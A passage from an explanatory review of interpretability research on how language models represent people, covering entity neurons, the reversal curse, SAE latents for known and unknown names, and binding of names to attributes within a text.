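For the 69 entities that failed, the model may rely on several neurons or have another way to reach the same facts. The method may also have picked the wrong neuron. George W. Bush's candidate was one of 16 in layer 0, the first layer, and all 16 failed. Most of the processing that combines the words of a name happens in later layers, so these candidates may have responded to only part of the name.

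### "Who is the spouse of X?"

Suppressing a neuron could reduce recall by making a name look unfamiliar, since some latents in language models mark whether a name is known. The experiment with the placeholder X avoids this problem, because the cell has to supply the identity of an entity that the prompt doesn't name. For Obama, the procedure went as follows:

1. They asked the model "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and checked that it knew the answer.
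2. They replaced the name, so that the question became "Who is the spouse of X?"
3. At the position of X, in the layer of the Obama cell, they replaced the activations with an average over many entities. The model then had a sign that X was some entity, but no information about which one.
4. They changed the activation of neuron 10941 alone. If m is its average for entities and v is its value when the text names Obama, they set it to m + α(v − m), where α controls the strength.
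5. They let the later layers run as usual and counted the answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely continuations.

They did this for the 131 entities whose neurons had passed the ablation test, with two questions about each. They kept only the 109 of 262 questions for which the model had a correct answer among its top five when given the real name. The model recovered 1.8 per cent of these answers with the average alone, 63.3 per cent with the right neuron activated, and 1.8 per cent with a different entity's neuron activated, so strongly activating just any neuron was not enough.

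Activating several cells worked little better than activating one. Of the 79 entities covered by the 109 questions, 41 passed with a single cell and 42 with up to five. Geva and colleagues found facts about a subject spread across many early MLP layers and attention heads, and a single neuron could not hold all of them. Yona and colleagues suggest that an entity cell works like an entry in a vocabulary of entities, identifying the entity while other parts of the network supply the facts.

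One weakness of the experiment is how strong the injection can be. Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity. If a neuron's average across entities were 1 and its value for Obama were 4, an α of 16 would set it to 49, far above its value in ordinary text about him. They acknowledge that choosing the best α for each entity makes the results optimistic and that a fixed α would be a better test.

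Scoring only the first token also allows a simpler explanation. Activating the Obama cell might make "Michelle" more likely whatever the question, because she is strongly associated with him. Asking many different questions about the same person and checking that the answers change appropriately would rule this out. Two questions per entity, some of which the model could not answer anyway, give only limited evidence.

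### Spellings, languages and further training

Most spellings and phrasings of Obama's name lead to the same neuron, so the neuron doesn't depend on one exact string of letters. Yona and colleagues also found that "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. The different scripts are the best evidence that these neurons don't depend on spelling, because they have no letters in common. These tests covered one person, one agency and one city, so they don't show how many other entity cells are as robust.

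The cells also persisted through instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama, had the same top neuron as before, and 123 cells passed the ablation test. The candidates are therefore unlikely to have ranked first merely by chance. But the tuned model started from the original's weights. There is no reason to expect a model trained from scratch to use neuron 10941 for Obama, and in the newer Qwen3-8B his top neuron was number 2883 in layer 0.

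### Cells that several entities share

The stability score doesn't compare entities, so the full list of top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B gives a better idea of how specific these neurons are. Three pairs of entities share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, so these neurons seem to respond more to the last word than to the entity.

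The ablation results partly fit this explanation. Madrid and Atlético both passed the test with their shared neuron, so suppressing it damages recall of both a city and a football club. Troy passed and Helen did not, so her top neuron seems to be important for recalling the city instead. But Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons despite ending in the same word, so the last word does not always determine which neuron ranks highest. Some of the human cells that Quian Quiroga recorded also responded to more than one subject, but those subjects were often connected in the patient's experience.

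Every other pair among the 200 entities, including Barack Obama and Donald Trump, has separate top neurons. The list included neither Michelle Obama nor Joe Biden, so this doesn't show that the Obama neuron is exclusive to him.

### Other models

The researchers found candidate neurons in all seven models, but the interventions worked much less reliably outside Qwen2.5. In the comparison below, an injection counts as successful if it raised the probability of the right answer to at least 30 per cent of its level with the real name and beat the controls by a set margin.

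| Model | Cells that passed the ablation test, of 200 | Entities with successful injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo has far fewer cells that pass the ablation test, but injection works for a similar share of them as in Qwen2.5. Its cells seem less selective, because suppressing one also reduced recall of the control entity. In the four models outside the Qwen family, the candidates were usually in deeper layers and more spread out, and the top neuron stayed the same in only 30 to 50 per cent of attempts when the form of a name changed. Within the Qwen family, Qwen3-8B was intermediate. The Obama and Trump test was so noisy in that model that the researchers also reported London and Paris, which were more clearly separated.

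Yona and colleagues suggest that the composition of Qwen's training data may explain the difference, but they did not test this. Other models may represent the same people with groups of neurons, which a method that ranks neurons one at a time would miss. The results support the existence of entity cells for many popular entities in one small model and its tuned version, but not for every famous person or everyone named in the training data.

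### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't use a connection between two names in both directions. This doesn't fit well with the idea, suggested by entity cells, that a model has one record per person and a neuron that gives access to it. If a model had a single record of Tom Cruise that included his mother's name, it should be able to get from her name to his as well as from his to hers.

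"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. In some facts the description came before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". After this training, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first in training, accuracy was 50 per cent from name to description and zero from description to name. In that second case, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples in both orders did not help.

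The gap was similar for real celebrities. In a test on 1,000 popular celebrities, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, yet could not name her son. The researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its safety training might have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap.

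The failure affects facts stored in a model's weights, but models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the conversation. If Joan Tarrant mentions that Mr Hale is her landlord, an assistant can work out who Mr Hale's tenant is.

The usual explanation starts from the fact that training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rewards the model for predicting her name after his. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the same training does not directly reward predicting his name after hers. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training update may add information about the mother to the model's representation of her son without changing its representation of her. They also note that the edits of Meng and colleagues work in only one direction.

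This is compatible with the evidence for entity cells. In every test by Yona and colleagues, the prompt contained either the entity's name or an activation that replaced it. They showed that a cell can give the model access to facts about Obama when he is the subject of the prompt. They did not test whether the cell becomes active when the model has to identify Obama from a fact about him, as in "Who is Michelle Obama's husband?" The cell could reliably give access to facts about Obama without helping to produce his name.

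Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that models represent a person differently in these two roles. Lower layers recognise a name that appears in the text, while upper layers prepare a name the model is about to write, and training doesn't reliably connect the two representations. To test this, they trained small transformers in which each invented entity had its own vector as both input and output, with no name to recognise or spell out. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When the researchers gave the entities two-token names, accuracy on reversed facts fell to zero.

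Wang and Sun also describe a problem for people with similar names. Suppose that a and b are a layer's vectors for two people, and that α and β are the patterns of neuron activations that produce them. If both people occur in the same training step, a changes by

Δa = −η(α·α)gₐ − η(α·β)g_b,

where η is the size of the step, and −gₐ and −g_b are the directions in which a and b should move to reduce the model's error. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α·α is 2 and α·β is 1. For every two units that a moves in its own direction, it moves one unit in the direction meant for the other person. The effect disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap. For George Washington and George W. Bush, some overlap seems likely.

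They addressed the two problems separately. To make the representations consistent, they trained models to predict the vector of the answer instead of its words. The models could then reverse many facts, but performance fell as more entities shared a first or last name, and in deeper models it could drop to near zero when 20 entities shared each name. Adding a special memory layer, which in effect gave each name its own slot, reduced the interference and improved the results considerably. But the memory layer did not help a standard model. An entity cell is a little like such a slot, so this is a reason to doubt that facts about people would be reversible even if each person had a perfectly exclusive cell.

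### Whether better training produces a single record

Other researchers have reduced the curse by changing how models train. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on reversed text in which names kept their normal word order. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even trillions of tokens may contain them in only one direction.

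Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, instead added statements that contain no new facts. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented married couples. Alongside "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", they included "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model could then name Bob's wife about half the time, up from almost never. Accuracy fell sharply with the length of the name, from nearly 100 per cent when single-token numbers replaced the names to 10 per cent for three-token names. The plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" had no such effect. The model sometimes learned to repeat the name in the question, and answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

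None of these results establishes that the improved models have one record per person. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for such a record directly. They compared two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. With invented celebrities, a BERT model trained this way answered 86.4 per cent of the reversed questions, and a Gemma model trained with a related method answered 45 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the source entity, which the reversed question asks for, so the models had to practise predicting it. The useful statement in the experiment by Ma and colleagues also makes the model predict "Alice" after a phrase about a wife, which may be why it worked when the plainer one didn't.

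Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' MLP activations for 20 facts and their reversals. If the models stored each fact in a single record, the activations for "A's mother is B" and "B's child is A" should have been more alike than those for unrelated facts. In both kinds of model they were far apart. The researchers also trained a probe on the differences between pairs of activations, to test whether facts differed from their reversals in a consistent way. In Gemma, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In BERT, it confused them mainly with pairs of facts about the same entity.

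They conclude that the models probably learned two entries for each fact, one for each direction. A linear probe could have missed a more complicated connection between the entries, and the two measures give conflicting results on which training method groups facts more strongly by entity. Still, a model can answer questions about a person in both directions without storing one record that both answers use.

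## Latents that mark a name as known or unknown

The formula that Yona and colleagues used to find entity cells ranks some neuron first for every name, even when the model has no facts about the person. To reliably decline questions about people who barely appear in its training data, a chat assistant needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. Otherwise, it may hallucinate, producing fluent text that is false or has no basis. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported SAE latents that provide such a sign. In Google's Gemma 2 models, one latent is active mostly at names the model can recall facts about, and another mostly at names it can't.

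### The SAE equations

An SAE works on one vector at a time, usually the residual stream at one layer and one token. Call this vector x. In the SAEs that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the activation of latent number i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a vector of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned number. The product eᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. ReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. If bᵢ is −3, an input with eᵢ · x = 5 gives the latent an activation of 2, and an input with eᵢ · x = 2 leaves it inactive.

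The SAE then rebuilds the original vector as

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, c is a learned vector that is the same for every input, and Σᵢ means a sum over all latents. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and no single latent would have to correspond to anything recognisable. With it, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third was missing from the dictionary.

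Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Each latent in these SAEs also has a learned threshold below which its activation is zero, and the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their activations. The researchers steered with latent j by replacing x with x + αdⱼ, where α sets the strength. This is equivalent to raising the latent's activation by α in the second equation.

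### Players, films, cities and songs

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They asked Gemma 2 to complete statements about each one, such as a player's birthplace, a film's director or a song's artist. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels describe what a particular model can recall, so a player could be labelled known for the version with nine billion parameters and unknown for the one with two billion. The labels are also approximate, because a model can get some attributes right by guessing.

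At the last token of each name, the researchers recorded which latents were active. A latent's separation score for known entities is

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

If a latent is active on 900 of 1,000 known players and 50 of 1,000 unknown ones, its score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. For latents that mark unknown names, the two terms swap places. The best scores rose through the early layers of the smaller Gemma model, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which early layers gather stored facts at the end of a name. A sign of whether the model has those facts would have to come after that.

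Ferrando and colleagues wanted latents that work for every type of entity, so they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types. In an invented example, a latent that scores 0.95 for players but 0.10 for cities would rank below one that scores 0.70, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.55, because its lowest score is 0.10 and the other's is 0.55. They also excluded latents active on more than 2 per cent of tokens in random text.

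In the smaller Gemma model, the top-ranked known latent was active for LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown latent was active for a player called Wilson Brown, a city called Anthon, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active for "Michael Joordan", so one extra letter was enough to make a famous name register as unknown. By contrast, Yona and colleagues found the same Obama neuron for most spellings of his name.

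The tokens in an unfamiliar name are also hard for the model to predict, so these latents might only track how predictable a token is. To check, the researchers compared the latents' activations on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given each token. In the smaller Gemma model, the correlation was 0.067 for the known latent and almost exactly zero for the unknown one. Tokens that activated the unknown latent were modestly less predictable than average.

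Another check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the smaller Gemma model, the unknown latent was active on 53 per cent of the titles and the known latent on 6 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers repeated the search for latents, the figures were 76 and 13 per cent. The unknown latent was active more often than the known one in both models, as expected, but Gemma's missed almost half of the new songs. Some titles may have appeared in the training data, for instance as the names of older songs.

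### Steering a chat model

Gemma 2 comes as a base model, which continues text, and as a chat model, which Google fine-tuned partly on examples of declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found the latents with SAEs trained on the base model, then used the latents' directions to steer the chat model. They tested the chat model on samples of 100 questions about unknown entities.

The smaller chat model already refused some of these questions. Adding the unknown direction raised refusals to nearly 100 per cent for all four types. When the researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along this direction, refusals fell sharply. They also steered with ten random latents for comparison. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker results. The directions came from a base model, so fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal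 to a signal that already existed.

The evidence for the known latent is much weaker. In the best-known example, Gemma declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but invented an answer after the researchers added the known direction. But across the full set of questions, adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly in the smaller Gemma model and not at all in Llama.

These interventions were all strong. In Gemma, α was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector it was added to. The paper includes a series of answers about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the smaller model. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200 it answered that it had no access to such information, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it mentioned baseball. A refusal at one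 strength is therefore limited evidence about what the latent does at its normal activation.

The latents also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention is divided into heads, each with its own pattern of positions it reads from. In the smaller Gemma model, one head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 were important for fetching attributes. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promoted words including "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". From the end of the prompt, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction at a name reduced their attention to that name, even if it was famous, and adding the known direction increased their attention.

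An attention head sets how much it reads from each earlier position by comparing a vector at that position, the key, with one at the reading position, the query. The model computes the key from the residual stream, so a latent active at a name could change how much later heads read from the name. To test whether this effect was specific, the researchers compared each latent with ten random ones. The known latent raised attention significantly more than all ten random latents in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma model and all ten in Llama. In the larger Gemma model it did so for only one of the ten, but the second-ranked unknown latent did so for nine. An unfamiliar name can therefore make a refusal more likely and also reduce how much the model retrieves about the name.

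### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLP layers compute rather than the activations at one point. It had 30 million latents, and the researchers could estimate which ones raised or lowered others on a given prompt.

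In one experiment, Claude was asked which sports Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin play. Batkin is a name it has no facts about. When Claude merely continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

The apology came from a group of "can't answer" latents. Latents that are active in any exchange between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the circuit favours refusal by default. When the question is about Batkin, latents for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When it is about Jordan, latents specific to him activate a more general group for known entities and known answers. That group suppresses the "can't answer" latents, and the model replies "Basketball".

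When the researchers increased the general known-answer latents in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Reducing these latents in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified". Activating the unfamiliar-name latents wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions needed strengths well above the latents' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from these successes.

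The same circuit can cause a hallucination. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated several of the latents for known entities and known answers, although the model did not have the answer. When the researchers suppressed these latents strongly enough, Claude refused to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the known-answer latents stayed inactive and Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

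### Recognising a name and answering correctly

The Karpathy case suggests that a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this gap in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each type.

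Brzezinka used no SAEs. One of the measures was how much of a layer's activity was concentrated in a few neurons. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²,

and the concentration is Σᵢ pᵢ². If one neuron accounts for all the activity, the concentration is 1; if four neurons share it equally, it is 1/4. With this measure or a closely related one, Brzezinka could separate famous athletes from invented ones with a score of at least 0.95 in every model. The score is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen pair correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. A trained probe reached 0.99 or higher. The length of the name in tokens gave a floor of 0.68 in the smaller models and 0.61 in the larger ones.

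Real but obscure athletes were as easy to separate from famous ones as invented athletes were, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking strange. The measures also partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones, scoring between 0.70 and 0.82, so the wording of the invented names probably had some effect. A probe trained on one type of entity averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 on the others, depending on the model. This supports Ferrando and colleagues' claim that some signs of familiarity are shared across types.

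The signal was almost as strong in the smallest model as in the largest, but the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6 and 33. No measure consistently predicted which famous athletes a model would answer correctly about. Of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, only two were refusals. In these models, the activations that clearly showed whether a name was familiar had almost no effect on whether the model answered.

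Ferrando and colleagues also searched directly for latents that predict wrong answers. In an earlier Gemma chat model, the best one separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.73. It was active on texts about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a hallucination detector on 100 latents that push the model towards wrong answers, without considering familiarity. Predicting an error seems to require more than knowing whether the model recognises the name.

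*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) defines familiarity as how likely a model is to have encountered an entity, or related claims, during training, and estimates it partly from how prominent something is in literature and the media. Familiarity in this sense doesn't indicate whether someone exists, since Sherlock Holmes is familiar and most living people are not.

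### Familiarity is not identity

The known latent in Gemma is active for both LeBron James and San Francisco, so it can't represent either one specifically. It may indicate that the model has facts to retrieve, but something else has to determine which person or place those facts are about. The unknown latent is just as general. It was active for Wilson Brown and the city of Anthon, and it would probably be active for Joan Tarrant if she gave the model her name. The experiments used isolated questions, so they don't show whether it would become inactive after she told the assistant about her work and her leaking roof.

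The search method selected for this generality. A latent active only for LeBron James would fire on one of 1,000 known players, so its separation score would be 0.001 for players and zero for cities. Such latents might exist in the same SAEs, but the method ranks latents by their lowest score across four types, which would put these near the bottom.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of latent, with the ones related to Jordan feeding into the general ones for known entities. The two kinds should affect answers about someone else differently, and an informal experiment with the smaller Gemma model gives some evidence that they do. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* identified 4,697 transcoder latents that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about Michael Batkin. Adding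 them to the Batkin prompt at twice their strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent and made it the most likely answer. Activating the general latents in Claude had instead produced a seemingly random sport.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because the models were different and many of the 4,697 latents probably had nothing to do with who Jordan is. At five times their strength, the latents lowered the probability of "basketball" to 1.6 per cent. Ablating all of them in the original Jordan prompt did about as much damage as ablating the same number of random latents.

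The post also challenges the idea that a few shared latents are responsible for recognising entities. It identifies 106 latents that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for the invented names they were paired with. Ablating these latents produced a drop of only 1.8 per cent, compared with an average of 7.0 per cent for random sets, but each random set contained 535 latents, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The experiment also used the base model, which has no default tendency to refuse, whereas Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals in the chat model. The shared latents could matter for refusal and still have little effect on how a base model completes a sentence about basketball.

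### Latents for one famous person

Templeton and colleagues found latents that seem to be much more specific. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, lists latents for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, which are active on descriptions of these people and on relevant historical context. The passages that most strongly activate the Franklin latent mention Watson and Crick's use of her research and the X-ray image that contributed to the discovery of DNA's structure.

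These examples show only the strongest activations. At lower activations, the latents might also respond to a person's associates, as the Trump neuron in CLIP does. Templeton and colleagues didn't publish an analysis of the Lincoln latent with other presidents as controls, but they studied a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge more closely. They took about 1,000 texts that activated it and had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text matched the latent's label. Almost all the strongest activations came from references to the bridge, while weaker ones also came from references to other landmarks and tourist attractions.

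*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming the Golden Gate Bridge latent after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the label fits weak activations less well, but argue that the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. The objection would be more serious if someone used the Lincoln latent to refer to Lincoln in an objective, because the objective might also pick up his generals, his biographers and the Civil War.

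The bridge latent does have some properties that a good representation of a person would need. In each of several languages, it was the most active latent, on average, for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, and it responds to photographs of the bridge although the SAE was trained only on text. It also affects the model's output. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a latent activates when its subject comes up, because an unbiased sample of texts about that subject is difficult to collect.

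These latents are probably different from entity cells. The researchers compared a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The sample was not limited to person latents, so a few of those might still correspond closely to a neuron.

The number of latents in an SAE also affects what each one stands for. The smallest SAE had a latent for San Francisco, which corresponded to two latents in the medium one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. A latent for Lincoln could likewise split into several, perhaps for his presidency, his assassination and his face on the penny. An objective that used only one of these would miss texts about the rest of his life. Researchers choose the number of latents when they build the SAE, and even retraining one at the same size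 may give different latents.

### Who gets a latent

Templeton and colleagues also examined which things have a latent of their own. They gave Claude a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents at the phrase's last token. Claude explained what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the subject. A latent for mid-twentieth-century physicists would barely count if its explanation added "especially Richard Feynman", and would not count otherwise.

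Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest SAE. They counted how often various chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the training data, and found that the more often something appeared, the more likely it was to have a latent. In each SAE, the chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents still in use. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million in use. Something would therefore need to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens to have a 50 per cent chance of its own latent.

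By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion working latents to include one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. The researchers did not test the rule on people. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can name, whereas many people share surnames and some share full names. A latent that responds to "Washington" could represent the president, the city or the state. If the rule applies to people, those with their own latents will mostly be famous. A larger SAE would have latents for more people, but never for Joan, because the training data don't mention her.

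A model can have information about something that has no latent of its own, just as CLIP can recognise people for whom it has no dedicated neuron. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York state would together specify New York City.

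## How a model keeps people apart within one text

Entity cells and SAE latents for famous people depend on facts stored in the weights during training. But when a model reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?", only the text connects this Bob with Rome. To answer correctly, the model has to register which name goes with which city as it processes the sentences. Detecting all four words isn't enough, because "Alice lives in Rome. Bob lives in Paris" contains the same ones. Psychologists and AI researchers call the problem of keeping track of such pairings the binding problem.

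### A tag shared by a name and a city

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds an abstract tag, or binding ID, to each name and a matching tag to whatever belongs with it. They worked mainly with a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, and their texts placed people in the capitals of various countries. Applied to Bob, their account is that the vector at his name is roughly

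n(Bob) + t₂,

and the vector at his city is roughly

c(Rome) + u₂,

where n(Bob) and c(Rome) are what the words themselves contribute, and t₂ and u₂ are the two halves of tag 2. Alice and Paris have t₁ and u₁ instead. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the city whose tag matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from one text into another. Suppose another text reads "Carol lives in Oslo. Dan lives in Cairo." If the vector at "Rome" contains everything the model uses about Bob's city, replacing it with the one at "Cairo" should make the model answer that Bob lives in Cairo and Alice still lives in Paris. The model's answers changed as predicted. When the researchers replaced both a name and its attribute, the model answered correctly about the new person and gave no clear answer about the old one.

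The researchers also altered the position information attached to the two names, so that later attention operated as if the names had swapped places. The model's answers barely changed, so it doesn't match Bob with Rome merely because the words are close together.

In the most direct test, they changed only the tags. By averaging over many texts, they estimated the difference Δ = u₂ − u₁. Adding Δ to the vector at "Paris" turns u₁ into u₂, and subtracting it from the vector at "Rome" turns u₂ into u₁, so Bob's tag should now match Paris. Exchanging the names' tags should have the same effect, and exchanging both sets should cancel out. The table gives the model's accuracy, judged by what the text originally stated:

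| Tags exchanged | Questions about the person named first | Questions about the person named second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the two places | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the two names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In other tests, on texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added tags taken from other kinds of text. Accuracy rose to 0.71 with tags from sentences about coloured shapes and to 0.47 with tags from short biographies, compared with 0.88 with tags from the same kind of text. Because a tag that once marked a square can also mark Bob, it can't contain anything specific to him.

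Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method instead.

### Order of mention

Bob's tag seems to differ from Alice's mainly because the text mentions him after her. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a small set of directions that primarily encode the order in which entities and attributes appear. Changing the activations along these directions changes which attribute the model assigns to which entity. This is compatible with the experiment that swapped the names, because the vectors already contained the order of mention before the swap.

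Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses these ordering tags to reach an answer. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They describe a repeated operation that they call a lookback. The model copies a tag to two positions. One copy, the address, sits next to information that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, travels to the position where the model needs the information, and attention matches the two. For Alice and Bob, the steps would be:

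1. At "Bob", the vector encodes "second person", and at "Rome" it encodes "second city".
2. Attention copies Bob's tag to "Rome", where it serves as an address.
3. The question brings another copy of Bob's tag to the end of the text. Attention matches it with the address and retrieves "second city", but not yet the word "Rome".
4. Another lookback uses "second city" to retrieve the word.

An experiment that copies a vector from one text to another supports the last two steps. Suppose a second text reads "Bob lives in Oslo. Alice lives in Cairo. Where does Bob live?" Researchers copy the vector at the end of this text into the model while it processes the original one. The right answer is "Rome" in the original text and "Oslo" in the second. If the vector contains only "first city", the model should answer "Paris", the first city in the original text. Prakash and colleagues ran this experiment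 with drinks instead of cities. When they copied the vector from any layer between 34 and 52, the model gave the equivalent of "Paris". After layer 56, it gave the equivalent of "Oslo", because by then the model had already retrieved the word.

Each experiment used 80 stories, chosen only from those the model had answered correctly. The results therefore describe how the model succeeds, and it may do something else when it fails. The stories were very simple, with two characters and one sentence about what each did.

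### Longer lists of people

With only two people, order is an easy way to tell them apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups of related items. They distinguished three signals that a model could use to find an answer. Their method works on a longer version of the example, "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Carol lives in Oslo. Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Dan live?" The text from which they copy the final vector could be "Bob lives in Oslo. Alice lives in Rome. Carol lives in Paris. Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Bob live?" Each signal predicts a different answer when that vector replaces the original one:

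| Signal | What the copied vector contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The first group | Paris |
| Lexical | The group containing "Bob" | Rome |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "Oslo" | Oslo |

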